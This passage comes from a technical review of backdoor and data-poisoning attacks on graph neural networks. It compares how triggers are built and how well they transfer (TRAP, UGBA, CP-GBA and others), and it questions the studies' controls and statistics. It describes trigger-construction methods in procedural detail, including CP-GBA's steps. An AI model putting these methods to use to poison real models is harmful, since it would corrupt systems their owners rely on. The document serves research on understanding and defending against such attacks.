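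(z_A + t) · (z_B + t) = z_A · z_B + t · (z_A + z_B) + t · t

The last term is never negative, and it grows with the length of t. If z_A is (1, 0) and z_B is (−1, 0), their product is −1 and the predicted probability of a link is 27%. Adding t = (0, 2) to both vectors raises the product to 3 and the probability to 95%. Training on the poisoned pairs tends to make t longer. Because so few clean nodes have the rare features, t can probably grow without harming the model's other predictions.

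In a clean model, t · t is positive too, so the trigger may have some effect even without a backdoor. Sun and colleagues don't report how large that effect is.

Even so, the single-node attack did better than Link-Backdoor, an earlier attack that uses far more information because it shapes a subgraph trigger with gradients from the target model. Against a graph auto-encoder on Cora, the single-node attack had an ASR of 99.0% with poisoned pairs equal to 1% of the number of nodes, compared with 81.3% for Link-Backdoor at 10%. On CS, the figures were 98.4% and 50.6%. Sun and colleagues took the Link-Backdoor results from its original paper, so the conditions may not have been identical.

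Because no model is used to design the trigger, it can't be too closely fitted to a model that differs from the unknown target. An incomplete copy of the data might also be enough, as long as it shows which features are rare. However, the attacker can't test or improve the trigger before using it. On Cora, a trigger that set only about three features had an ASR of 94.3% against the graph auto-encoder but 66.5% against ARVGA, a more elaborate variant. Setting about 72 features raised both above 99%, but an attacker without a surrogate couldn't know that the larger number was needed.

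The tests also provide little evidence about unfamiliar architectures, because all four target models have two-layer GCN encoders and differ mainly in how they train and regularise the embeddings. Sun and colleagues consider only the transductive setting. The method probably wouldn't work for node classification, where the prediction has no equivalent of the t · t term to push every triggered node towards the class the attacker wants.

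### Triggers drawn from the graph itself

Another approach starts from pieces of the real graph. *Attack by Yourself* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds a pool of subgraphs and uses them as triggers for node classification. Its attacker has a more ambitious goal than UGBA's and aims to send the same node to any of several target classes by changing the trigger.

They argue that generators aren't suited to this because they are small networks with no information about which subgraphs indicate which class. When they gave UGBA one generator per target class on Flickr, its attack success rate fell from 99.7% with one target class to 65.5% with three and 24.7% with seven. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also objects to generators because their triggers tend to look unlike the clean data.

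To build the pool, the attacker picks random unlabelled nodes and collects a small subgraph around each one, several hundred in all. The attacker also trains a GCN on clean data and selects the nodes to poison with UGBA's clustering method. Each candidate subgraph then gets a trial, in which the attacker attaches it to all of these nodes and measures the average change in the GCN's predicted probabilities:

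shift(t) = average over v in P of [ f_c(v with t) − f_c(v) ]

Here t is the subgraph, f_c is the clean GCN, and the result has one number for each class. Suppose there are three classes and the average probabilities go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.65 and 0.15. The shifts are −0.3, +0.35 and −0.05, so the subgraph shifts predictions towards the second class. The attacker assigns each subgraph whose largest shift is above 0.2 to the class with that shift, then keeps up to 40 of the strongest for each class.

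To move a node to a given class, the attacker takes the subgraph from that class's list whose features are most similar to the node's. They connect the node to the most similar node in the subgraph and to any others above a similarity threshold. More connections make the trigger stronger, but connections to dissimilar nodes make it easier to spot.

The attacker still needs a surrogate when using the pool. The clean GCN selects the subgraphs, and Li and colleagues then refine the whole pool against a second GCN with alternating updates like UGBA's. They say that triggers taken from the graph preserve its distribution of features, but the refinement can move the triggers away from the original subgraphs.

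With every class as a target, the pool had an average ASR of 97.4% on Cora and 83.8% on OGB-arxiv, while the best of the other attacks reached 87.7% and 68.8%. SBA scored 14.3% on Cora, or one in seven, which is what an attack would score if it had no control over which of the seven classes a node ends up in. The exception was Flickr without a defence, where GTA did better than the pool, with 93.1% against 90.4%. GTA also relies on a generator, so the small size of generators can't be the whole reason for UGBA's collapse there. UGBA's requirement that triggers resemble their nodes may be part of the problem.

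Li and colleagues also removed parts of their attack one at a time. These are the results on undefended Flickr, over GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE as targets:

| Version of the attack | Average ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.4% | 9.7 |
| Random edges within the subgraphs | 82.0% | 17.3 |
| Attach every node of the subgraph | 79.7% | 14.1 |
| Attach only the most similar node | 75.3% | 25.2 |
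| Random choice of subgraph from the pool | 69.8% | 35.6 |
| Random target class for each subgraph | 67.4% | 34.9 |
| Random features | 61.5% | 37.3 |

Real features matter much more than real edges. The attacker may not need a large pool of triggers. Liu and Li found that CP-GBA, which also uses a pool of subgraph triggers, did about as well on Cora with 20 of them as with 100.

The standard deviations may matter more than the averages to an attacker who doesn't know the target. With random features, the attack sometimes worked and sometimes failed badly, while the complete version was much more consistent. This is possibly because any model trained on the graph has to learn what its real features mean, so a trigger that starts from them depends less on the peculiarities of the surrogate. But the standard deviations appear to combine variation across repeated runs with differences between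 the three architectures, so the steadier results could also come from more reliable optimisation.

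## Do triggers transfer between architectures, and what does transfer mean?

Triggers built on a GCN often work on other architectures, but their attack success rate (ASR) can vary a lot between target models. The most direct evidence comes from the experiments on TRAP and UGBA. Both use a two-layer GCN as the surrogate model and measure ASR on several architectures trained on the poisoned data.

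The results are harder to interpret than they look, because the target model may have learned the trigger from the poisoned data, or the trigger may fool even GNNs trained on clean data.

### TRAP against four architectures

Yang and colleagues tested TRAP on four graph classification datasets: FRANKENSTEIN (4,337 molecules), Fingerprint (1,459 fingerprints), PROTEINS (1,113 proteins, labelled as enzymes or not) and WinMal (1,361 Windows programs, labelled as malicious or harmless). The target class was the one with the fewest graphs in each dataset. They took 10% of the graphs, all from outside the target class, and added a trigger to each by changing five edges. They put half of these graphs into the training data with false labels, for a poisoning rate of 5%, and used the other half to measure the ASR.

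They then trained a GCN, a GAT, a GIN and a GraphSAGE model on the poisoned data. For comparison, they did the same with SBA's random triggers and with the data-poisoning version of GTA. These are the ASRs for TRAP and GTA without a defence, with TRAP first in each cell:

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN | 96.0% / 94.3% | 82.1% / 90.2% | 98.2% / 68.0% | 100% / 95.2% |
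| Fingerprint | 72.4% / 68.2% | 86.2% / 69.4% | 75.9% / 43.2% | 58.6% / 65.9% |
| PROTEINS | 77.8% / 41.4% | 55.6% / 52.9% | 68.9% / 65.5% | 55.6% / 55.2% |
| WinMal | 75.9% / 11.8% | 72.2% / 46.2% | 61.1% / 30.6% | 61.1% / 16.1% |

TRAP has the highest ASR in 14 of the 16 cases, and GTA has the highest in the other two, against GAT on FRANKENSTEIN and against GraphSAGE on Fingerprint. SBA's ASR ranges from 25.8% against GAT on PROTEINS to 92.1% against GIN on FRANKENSTEIN.

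On WinMal, TRAP's ASR is 76% against a GCN, which matches the surrogate, 72% against GAT, and 61% against both GIN and GraphSAGE. Contrary to what one would expect, a mismatch between target and surrogate doesn't lower the ASR on every dataset. On Fingerprint, the ASR is highest against GAT, and on FRANKENSTEIN it is higher against GIN and GraphSAGE than against the GCN.

On PROTEINS, TRAP beats GTA by 36 points against a GCN, the architecture of TRAP's surrogate, but by only 0.4 to 3.4 points against the other three architectures.

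The target models also share much of the surrogate's design. All of them have two layers, with 16 and 8 neurons, followed by a max-pooling readout and a fully connected classifier, and only the type of layer differs. Max pooling keeps the largest value across all nodes for each position in their representations, so if a flipped edge raises one node's value above all the others, the change will reach the classifier under any of the four architectures. The effect might be much smaller with a readout that averages over nodes.

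Yang and colleagues also doubled the width of the target models, to 32 and 16 neurons, and left the surrogate as it was:

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN | 87.9% / 92.5% | 88.4% / 91.4% | 98.3% / 55.3% | 97.7% / 72.7% |
| Fingerprint | 63.8% / 69.6% | 84.5% / 59.1% | 60.3% / 32.6% | 55.2% / 44.7% |
| PROTEINS | 80.0% / 62.1% | 62.2% / 19.4% | 53.3% / 17.2% | 44.4% / 31.3% |
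| WinMal | 77.8% / 21.2% | 88.9% / 10.3% | 53.7% / 12.9% | 70.4% / 29.4% |

GTA wins three of these comparisons, two on FRANKENSTEIN (with GCN and GAT as targets) and one on Fingerprint (with GCN). On PROTEINS, TRAP is ahead of GTA for every target in Yang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that GTA wins there too.

Widening the target model has no consistent effect on TRAP. Its ASR against GAT on WinMal rose from 72.2% to 88.9%, while its ASR against GIN on PROTEINS fell from 68.9% to 53.3%. GTA's ASR often fell further, for example from 65.5% to 17.2% against GIN on PROTEINS, and Yang and colleagues conclude that GTA is sensitive to the target's structure. The test is mild because the wider models still have two layers, so it's unclear how either attack would do against a deeper network.

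### How precise are TRAP's results?

Some of these differences are probably noise. Yang and colleagues don't state how many triggered graphs they tested, but the percentages suggest the numbers were small. All eight of TRAP's rates on PROTEINS are multiples of 1/45, such as 35/45 = 77.8% and 25/45 = 55.6%. The rates on WinMal fit 54 test graphs, those on Fingerprint fit 58, and nearly all of those on FRANKENSTEIN fit 173. These counts are inferred, but such a consistent fit is unlikely to be a coincidence.

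The standard error of a rate p measured on n graphs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 6 points for 35 successes out of 45 and about 7 points for 25 out of 45. TRAP leads GTA on PROTEINS by at most 3.4 points, well below either standard error.

On WinMal, TRAP's success rate was 76% against a GCN and 61% against GraphSAGE, or 41 successes compared with 33. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points if we treat the two results as independent, so WinMal alone is weak evidence that TRAP works less well on GraphSAGE. Fingerprint and PROTEINS strengthen the evidence, since GraphSAGE was also the harder target there, by 14 and 22 points.

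The whole-number fits also suggest that each figure comes from a single training run, because an average over several runs would usually fall between two multiples of 1/45. If so, the standard error leaves out the variation between training runs, and the true uncertainty is larger.

GTA's rates fit other counts. On WinMal, they fit between 31 and 39 test graphs, depending on the target model. For example, 11.8% could be 4 out of 34. The two attacks apparently weren't tested on the same graphs. This hardly matters for TRAP's 64-point lead against a GCN on WinMal, but it makes the close comparisons even less informative.

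### UGBA's results by architecture

Dai and colleagues tested transfer for node classification. They poisoned 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in Pubmed, 80 in Flickr and 160 in OGB-arxiv, with triggers of at most three nodes, then trained GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models five times each. Their main results are averages over all 15 runs. These are the ASRs by target model, with standard deviations over the five runs and the average of the three rates:

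| Dataset and attack | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GTA | 98.9 ± 0.8% | 99.5 ± 0.4% | 72.3 ± 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Cora, UGBA | 98.8 ± 0.1% | 92.7 ± 2.1% | 99.3 ± 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Pubmed, GTA | 92.8 ± 2.9% | 92.7 ± 3.5% | 91.2 ± 1.5% | 92.2% |
| Pubmed, UGBA | 96.3 ± 1.2% | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 100 ± 0.0% | 97.4% |
| Flickr, GTA | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 66.2 ± 34.9% | 88.6% |
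| Flickr, UGBA | 96.9 ± 2.3% | 98.9 ± 0.3% | 96.5 ± 4.4% | 97.4% |
| OGB-arxiv, GTA | 75.2 ± 1.4% | 55.5 ± 2.3% | 94.3 ± 2.5% | 75.0% |
| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 98.8 ± 0.1% | 91.0 ± 0.8% | 100 ± 0.0% | 96.6% |

UGBA's lowest rate is 91.0%, which is strong evidence that its triggers work on all three architectures. GTA's rates vary much more. Its average on OGB-arxiv is 75.0%, but its rate is 55.5% on GraphSAGE and 94.3% on GAT, so the average is a poor guide for an attacker who doesn't know which architecture the target uses.

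One of the three targets is a GCN, like the surrogate, so the averages include a case with no change of architecture. Leaving out the GCN lowers GTA's average on Flickr from 88.6% to 83.0%. It makes almost no difference on OGB-arxiv, because GTA did better against GAT than against GCN. UGBA's ASR was also higher against GAT than against GCN on three of the four datasets, so a matching architecture isn't always the attacker's best case.

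GAT is the least predictable target. In the undefended results for UGBA, GTA and the two random-trigger attacks, only GAT has standard deviations above 10 points. This may be because GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so it might rely heavily on the trigger after one training run and ignore it after another. GTA's 66.2% on Flickr has a standard error of about 16 points after five runs. A real attacker usually poisons the data once and gets a single run, so the result could be far above or below the average. UGBA is more consistent, with a standard deviation of at most 4.4 points against GAT.

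The averages that Dai and colleagues report match the separate results on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but not on Pubmed. Their summary lists Pubmed averages of 86.6% for GTA and 92.3% for UGBA, about five points below the averages in the table, and they don't explain why. UGBA leads by about five points in both the summary and the table.

They also tuned every attack's settings on a validation set but didn't say which model they used to judge performance. A strict black-box attacker could only use the surrogate. If they used the target models for tuning, those models weren't fully unseen, and the rates might be somewhat too high.

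### Does the trigger fool clean models too?

Suppose TRAP finds two flips that lower the surrogate's loss for the target class by an estimated 0.7 and 0.4. These flips will probably have different effects on another GNN trained on the same clean data. The first might lower its loss by 0.5 and the second raise it by 0.2. The total reduction is then 0.3 instead of 1.1, but this may still be enough to change the prediction for a graph close to the boundary between classes.

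In adversarial transfer, the trigger exploits a weakness that the two models share, and no poisoning is needed. With a learned backdoor, the target model responds to the trigger because it was trained on poisoned examples. An attack can involve both, and the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish between them.

An attacker may not care whether a trigger depends on poisoned training data or also fools a clean model, but the model's owner should. If it also fools a clean model, removing every poisoned example won't stop the attack. The attacker could also skip the poisoning, which may be the most difficult and conspicuous part.

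Some researchers use "backdoor" both for weaknesses planted in a model and for weaknesses a clean model already has. In their survey, Yang, Li and Li describe a "natural backdoor" attack, in which the attacker doesn't alter the clean pre-trained encoder. The encoder's weakness to the trigger therefore can't be a learned backdoor.

Researchers can use a clean-target control to separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of the trigger itself. They train a second model with the same architecture on unpoisoned data, attach the same triggers to the same test inputs, and count how often this model predicts the target class. If the rate is 90% on the poisoned model and 60% on the clean one, the poisoning added 30 percentage points.

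*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) includes this control for image classifiers. Its triggers are small changes to an image's pixels, calculated on a surrogate model, and the attacker poisons 1% of the training data. The target is always a network called PreResNet18, while the surrogate varies:

| Surrogate model | ASR on the clean target | ASR on the poisoned target |
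|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.9% | 81.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.8% | 84.1% |
| ResNet18 | 61.4% | 96.8% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.5% | 96.5% |

On average, the triggers succeeded 55% of the time on a clean model and 90% of the time on a poisoned one, so the poisoning added about 34 percentage points. A researcher who measured only the poisoned model would have attributed the full 90% to the backdoor.

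The choice of surrogate also mattered more on the clean target, where the rates differed by up to 35 points, than on the poisoned one, where they differed by 15. Poisoning seems to make up for much of what the attacker loses by choosing the wrong surrogate. These are image models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to graphs, but there's no obvious reason for adversarial transfer to be negligible in GNNs.

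### The untriggered baseline

A second control measures how often a model assigns the target class to trigger-free inputs from other classes. With only two classes, this baseline is the model's error rate on the non-target class, which can be very high if the model is inaccurate.

FRANKENSTEIN is the worst example. The four architectures Yang and colleagues used reached only 59% to 67% accuracy on it when trained on clean data. GraphSAGE had the lowest accuracy, at 59.0%, barely better than the 55.4% from always choosing the larger class. If its error rate were the same for both classes, it would assign 41% of the non-target class to the target class even without a trigger.

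The baseline could also be quite different, because overall accuracy doesn't show which class the errors fall in. With an accuracy of 59.0% and the dataset's mix of classes, the baseline could be anywhere from 0% to about 74%, so TRAP's ASR of 100% against GraphSAGE is a gain of about 26 to 100 points.

The WinMal results are easier to trust. All four clean models are more than 80% accurate, so the baseline is at most about 32%. TRAP's rates of 61% to 76% are well above that, so the attack must have had an effect, whether or not the models learned a backdoor.

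An attack can also raise the baseline by damaging the model. GTA had an ASR of 65.5% against GIN on PROTEINS, but it reduced the model's accuracy on clean graphs by 17.9 points, from about 70% to 52%. A model with about 50% accuracy on a two-class problem may well put half of the untriggered graphs in the target class.

### Which studies ran the controls?

Zhang and colleagues report both controls for SBA, in their comparison of triggers in the training graphs, the test graphs, both or neither. From their four rates, one can estimate how much of the ASR depends on having the trigger in both places. On Twitter, the calculation is:

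82 (both) − 28 (training only) − 24 (test only) + 19 (neither) = 49 points

The same calculation gives 22 points on Bitcoin and only 11 on COLLAB. It assumes that the separate effects of poisoning and of the trigger add up, which is only roughly true. Still, it suggests that an ASR of 75%, as on COLLAB, can occur with a fairly weak backdoor. Zhang and colleagues ran these controls only on GIN, so the results don't show whether the learned part is similar in other architectures.

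Neither Yang and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues report a clean-target control or an untriggered baseline for their attacks. The omission is especially serious for TRAP because it designs every trigger to fool a clean GCN.

There is some indirect evidence, because Yang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data. TRAP trains its surrogate on clean data, so its method of choosing flips doesn't depend on how many graphs the attacker poisons. If the ASR rises with more poisoning, the increase should come from the poisoned data. These are the approximate rates on FRANKENSTEIN:

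| Target model | 1% poisoned | 7% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60% | 96% |
| GAT | 70% | 89% |
| GraphSAGE | 80% | 100% |
| GIN | 95% | 100% |

Poisoning clearly contributed to the attack on the GCN, where the ASR rose by about 36 points. The GIN result is much harder to explain. GIN may have learned the trigger almost completely from 1% of the data, or the triggers might have fooled most GIN models even without poisoning. Testing the triggers on a GIN trained without poisoned graphs, the missing clean-target control, would settle this.

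Even the increase for the GCN might not be entirely due to the trigger. The poisoned graphs have false labels, and adding more of them could push the model towards the target class even without the trigger. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, poisoning raised the rate for untriggered graphs by 5 to 12 points.

The results of another attack help to rule out ordinary mistakes as the cause of UGBA's ASRs above 90% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Dai and colleagues found that SBA-Samp, which uses random triggers, had an ASR of 0.0% on Flickr and at most 1.1% on OGB-arxiv. If the models had often assigned ordinary nodes to the target class, some of the nodes with random triggers would probably have ended up there too.

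This doesn't rule out adversarial transfer, because a random trigger hasn't been optimised to fool a model. Dai and colleagues also ran TDGIA, an evasion attack that attaches optimised nodes to its targets without any poisoning. Against RobustGCN, a GNN designed to resist attacks, TDGIA succeeded on 78.6% of the nodes in Flickr and 73.9% in OGB-arxiv, compared with 99.2% and 95.4% for UGBA.

Attached nodes can evidently do a lot of damage without a backdoor, but it's hard to say how much of UGBA's success this could explain. TDGIA uses different triggers, and Dai and colleagues don't make clear whether they count any wrong label as a success for TDGIA or only the target class. That choice could make a large difference on Flickr, where clean models already misclassify more than half of the nodes.

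### Why would a trigger transfer?

Yang and colleagues attribute TRAP's transfer to message passing, which all four of their architectures share. This must be part of the explanation, because TRAP changes only edges and a model that ignored them would be immune. But shared message passing doesn't guarantee success, since TRAP's ASR on PROTEINS varies from 56% to 78% between architectures that use it.

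This explanation applies equally to clean models, so it mainly explains adversarial transfer. The better it explains the result, the less reason there is to call that result a backdoor.

Liu and Li argue on theoretical grounds that a sufficiently expressive GNN can produce every class label if it receives the right local structure. This would mean that some trigger exists for each class in each model, but not that the same trigger works on two models, which is what transfer requires.

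The surrogate and the target may also behave alike because they learn from the same data. In the TRAP and UGBA experiments, the surrogate trains on the same graphs as the target, apart from the poisoning. Both models therefore learn which features and structures go with the target class in that dataset, including any accidental patterns that wouldn't appear in a fresh sample. A trigger could exploit those patterns in either model.

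Neither study trains the surrogate on different data from the target, so the transfer results apply to an attacker who doesn't know the architecture but has the complete training set. An attacker who scraped a social network a month before the platform trained its model might do worse, even if both used a GCN.

The best explanation for why a learned backdoor transfers is that some triggers are easy for almost any GNN to learn. The surrogate then hardly needs to resemble the target, because the target learns the trigger from the poisoned examples.

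SBA provides the clearest evidence for this because it has no surrogate, so its triggers can't be fitted to one. For the same reason, its success on several architectures isn't transfer in the strict sense. On Twitter, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 82% against GIN, 81% against SAGPool and 84% against HGP-SL. SAGPool and HGP-SL shrink the graph in stages as they process it, so these three targets differ from one another more than TRAP's do.

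Two of their other experiments suggest what makes a trigger easy to learn. In one, they deleted edges from the Twitter graphs to vary the graphs' density while keeping the trigger's density at 0.3. The ASR dipped when the two densities matched, presumably because the trigger then looked like any other part of the graph.

In the other, they changed where the trigger went. Placing it on randomly chosen nodes gave an ASR of 82% on Twitter, but placing it on the most densely connected nodes gave only 28%, the same rate as for a poisoned model on inputs without the trigger. The trigger is a dense cluster of edges, so putting it where one already existed probably changed very little and left the model almost nothing new to learn.

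Yang, Li and Li describe similar findings from other researchers, who found that subgraphs unlike those in normal data made much more effective triggers.

Even a distinctive trigger is easier for some models to learn than for others. When Yang and colleagues ran SBA on FRANKENSTEIN, its ASR was 92.1% against GIN but 50.8% against GAT. Random triggers can also fail when the poisoning budget is small. With 160 poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv, SBA-Samp failed on GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, while UGBA succeeded on all three. Optimising against a surrogate evidently gives the attacker an advantage over random triggers, but without the control it's unclear whether UGBA's triggers are easier to learn or better at fooling clean models.

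UGBA's triggers can still be unusual, although the method makes them resemble the nodes they attach to. It measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of two feature vectors, not their length. For example, the vectors (0.1, 0.2) and (10, 20) have a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible, even though the second is 100 times as long.

Dai and colleagues don't describe any limit on the norm of a trigger's feature vectors. If the generator produces very large values, they could dominate the average in a GCN and strongly affect GraphSAGE and GAT too. This would help explain why UGBA works so consistently across architectures, but it is a guess, because Dai and colleagues don't report the norms.

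All the target models in these experiments also used supervised learning. Liu and Li think that backdoors transfer poorly to other settings mainly because existing triggers depend too heavily on label supervision and their generators are too simple.

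## Do triggers still work when the target is trained by a different method?

In supervised learning, the false labels on the poisoned data shape the whole network. But many developers train GNNs in other ways, mostly because labels are expensive, and triggers built on a supervised surrogate can fail badly against these models. Liu and Li designed CP-GBA to overcome this and report average success rates above 90%, but some of its targets closely resembled the attacker's surrogate.

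### Contrastive learning

In contrastive learning, an encoder learns from a graph without labels. The training procedure makes two randomly altered copies of the graph, called views, for instance by deleting some edges and hiding some features. The encoder learns to give a node similar representations in both views and to keep different nodes apart. A common loss, InfoNCE, is roughly:

loss(v) = −log( e^s(v, v′) / sum over all nodes u of e^s(v, u′) )

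Here, s measures the similarity of two representations, v is a node in one view, v′ is the same node in the other view, and u′ runs over all the nodes in that other view. The loss is low when v is much more similar to v′ than to the other nodes in that view.

Labels are used only afterwards, to train a classifier on the finished representations, so a false label can't change the encoder. Nothing in the encoder's training pushes it to represent triggered nodes like members of the target class. The random alterations may even work against the attacker, because if one view loses the edge to the trigger and the other keeps it, the encoder learns to represent the node the same way with and without the trigger.

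The classifier still learns from the false labels, so a backdoor remains possible. But it works only if the encoder happens to represent triggered nodes differently enough for the classifier to separate them from the rest.

### Prompt learning

Prompt learning also uses a pre-trained encoder but freezes its parameters. To adapt it to a new task, the user learns a small addition to the input, called a prompt, and usually a small classifier. Wang, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Does Graph Prompt Work?*, write the goal as

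ω* = the ω that minimises the sum over G of loss( F(P_ω(G)) )

where F is the frozen model, ω stands for the numbers in the prompt, and P_ω is the operation that adds the prompt to a graph G. Liu and Li's experiments use three methods:

- GPF adds the same learned vector to the features of every node.
- All-in-one connects a small learned subgraph to the original nodes.
- GraphPrompt applies a learned vector to the model's internal representations.

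If the encoder was pre-trained on clean data, poisoning the new task's data doesn't change how the encoder responds to a trigger. Only the prompt and the classifier can learn the link between the trigger and the target class, and they may have too few parameters to learn it without losing accuracy on the new task.

### The failure on PubMed

Liu and Li used three older attacks, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, to build triggers on a supervised GCN, then tested the triggers on PubMed against targets trained in different ways. DPGBA, from *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, trains its triggers to look like clean data.

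| Target model | Training paradigm | GTA ASR | UGBA ASR | DPGBA ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Supervised | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| GraphPrompt | Prompt learning | 21.3% | 38.2% | 19.6% |

GTA also fell to 31.5% against GRACE, a contrastive method. A model that ignored the trigger and spread its predictions evenly over PubMed's three classes would score about 33%. The triggers may have had almost no effect on GraphPrompt.

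The GraphPrompt model was a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of 43.3%, but the older attacks also fail against a better one. In *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a frozen GCN with GraphPrompt that reached clean accuracies of 71.0% on PubMed and 73.7% on Cora. SBA, GTA and UGBA had ASRs of 17% to 31%. (The caption of their results table reverses ASR and clean accuracy, but they state in the text that no attack exceeded 32%.) Lin and colleagues suggest that a classifier with so few parameters tends to fit either the clean features or the trigger's features.

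A different training paradigm doesn't always stop a trigger, though. In Liu and Li's fuller results, UGBA's ASR averaged 65% across the three prompt-learning methods on PubMed. If the 38.2% for GraphPrompt comes from the same runs, GPF and All-in-one must have averaged about 78%. On Facebook, a network of 22,470 pages in four categories, UGBA did slightly better against contrastive targets (84%) than against supervised ones (80%).

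*Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on graph foundation models, which are pre-trained for reuse on many tasks. The models it tested learn to give each node a graph representation close to the embedding of its text description. CrossBA, an earlier attack whose trigger changes only the graph, had an average ASR of 42% across three such models and four datasets, with results from 26% to 77%.

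They then examined how one model represented attacked nodes on Cora. With a graph-only trigger, 6% of these nodes ended up closer to the target class's text than to their true class's text, the same share as without an attack. The poisoned nodes still had their original text, and training pulled their representations back towards it. The share rose to 97% with their own attack, STAG, which also changes the text. But STAG's attacker supplies the text encoder and uses a poison rate of 40%, so its setting is far from black-box.

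### How CP-GBA builds its triggers

Unlike the older attacks, CP-GBA trains its triggers through a frozen encoder and a prompt:

1. Train a two-layer GCN on the training graph. Starting from labelled nodes of the target class, collect subgraphs of a fixed size by moving outwards along the edges.
2. Use the GCN to represent each subgraph as a vector and group the vectors with K-means. Keep the most representative subgraphs as the pool of triggers.
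3. Take a frozen pre-trained encoder, attach triggers to the poisoned nodes, and train a prompt and a small classifier. They should give clean nodes their true labels and poisoned nodes the target class.
4. Hold the prompt and classifier fixed, and adjust the triggers so that the classifier assigns the target class to more of the unlabelled nodes that carry them. A penalty discourages edges between nodes with dissimilar features.
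5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results stop improving.

To attack a node v, CP-GBA scores every trigger t in the pool and attaches the one with the highest score:

score(t) = average over nodes i in t of cos( h_v, h_i )

Here h is a node's representation and cos is cosine similarity. If a trigger's three nodes have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to v, its score is 0.6. A trigger with 0.7 for all three would score higher, even though its closest node is less similar to v. On Cora, the ASR rose with trigger size up to about five nodes, then levelled off.

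CP-GBA differs from UGBA mainly in step 3. In UGBA, all of the surrogate's parameters can adapt to a trigger, so a trigger may succeed only because of that adaptation. CP-GBA's encoder can't adapt, so the trigger has to produce a useful change in the representation by itself, as it must against a target whose encoder never learns from the false labels.

### Undefended results

Liu and Li tested the attacks on supervised, contrastive and prompt-learning targets, with five runs for each. These are the average ASRs without a defence:

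| Dataset | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50% | 50% | 63% | 44% | 96% |
| PubMed | 62% | 68% | 70% | 67% | 96% |
| Facebook | 22% | 41% | 65% | 48% | 94% |
| OGB-arxiv | 19% | 24% | 70% | 73% | 92% |

CP-GBA is ahead by at least 19 points on every dataset, but some of the other averages are misleading. On PubMed, SBA had an ASR of 100% against contrastive targets, while the targets' clean accuracy fell from 84% to 20%. A model that assigned every node to the target class could produce both figures. Clean accuracy was also 20% for these targets under GTA, although it was 62% for GTA against GRACE in the smaller PubMed comparison.

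To find out whether prompt learning is responsible for CP-GBA's success, they replaced it with other ways of training the triggers. These are the results on Cora:

| Surrogate | Training paradigm | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-one | Prompt learning | 95.5% | 34.3% |
| GraphPrompt | Prompt learning | 94.9% | 32.5% |
| GPF | Prompt learning | 73.8% | 36.2% |
| GRACE | Contrastive | 91.5% | 76.5% |
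| CCA-SSG | Contrastive | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| GCN | Supervised | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| GAT | Supervised | 80.9% | 83.3% |

As a surrogate, All-in-one beats GCN by about 12 points on Cora and by similar margins on the other three datasets. GPF also uses prompt learning but does worse than every other surrogate on Cora, so prompt learning alone isn't enough to make a good surrogate. Liu and Li think All-in-one does best because its prompts are subgraphs, like the triggers.

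It's unclear which target models these figures cover. If Liu and Li had tested every surrogate's triggers on the same targets, clean accuracy should have been about the same in every row. Instead, it is close to the usual accuracy of models trained by the same paradigm as the surrogate. They may have tested each set of triggers on targets trained by that paradigm, in which case the 12-point gap could be partly because prompt-learning models are easier to attack.

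Another of their results does support prompt learning. Triggers trained by prompt learning have a listed ASR of 94.8% for GAT on Cora, and their clean accuracy is 83.3%, the same as in the GAT row above. If both figures are for a GAT target, prompt learning produced better triggers for it than a supervised GAT did.

### How unfamiliar were the targets?

CP-GBA's attacker isn't supposed to know how the target will be trained. In the experiments, the attacker's frozen encoder was a three-layer GCN that Liu and Li pre-trained on Cora with GRACE. The prompt-learning targets used a two-layer GCN, also pre-trained on Cora, whichever dataset was being attacked. The two encoders may therefore respond to a trigger in much the same way. A real attacker wouldn't necessarily know which graph the target's encoder was pre-trained on, and these tests don't show how well the triggers would work if it was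 a different graph.

GRACE was also one of the two contrastive methods among the targets, so CCA-SSG was the only unfamiliar contrastive target. The supervised targets differed more from the surrogate because they trained from scratch on the poisoned graph, so successful attacks on them are better evidence that triggers transfer between paradigms.

The prompt-learning targets were also weak classifiers. Before any attack, their clean accuracy averaged 44% on PubMed and 30% on Cora, where supervised models reached 81%, so few owners would choose them. Their low accuracy also makes the untriggered baseline important, but Liu and Li report neither that baseline nor a clean-target control. The control matters because a trigger trained against one frozen encoder might fool a similar one even if the user's data contained no poison.

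### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and Li also offer a theoretical reason for the transfer, adapted from Wang and colleagues. Let F be a frozen model and C(G) the output that would be ideal for graph G on a new task. The theorem states that some "bridge graph" B always exists for which

F(B) = C(G)

A good enough change to the input could therefore have the same effect as retraining the model. Liu and Li define the bridge graph as the original graph plus a trigger, and argue that training the trigger through a prompt brings the bridge graph close to the graph whose existence the theorem guarantees.

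The theorem doesn't show that this happens, because its proof relies on F being able to produce every possible output from some graph, and that graph may look nothing like G with a few nodes attached. Liu and Li deal with this by defining the two graphs to be the same. Wang and colleagues treat finding a bridge graph as a separate and much harder problem. They prove that a prompt can reach one for certain GCNs, but only bound the remaining error for others. A GPF prompt changes the features of every node in the graph, which an attacker's trigger can't do.

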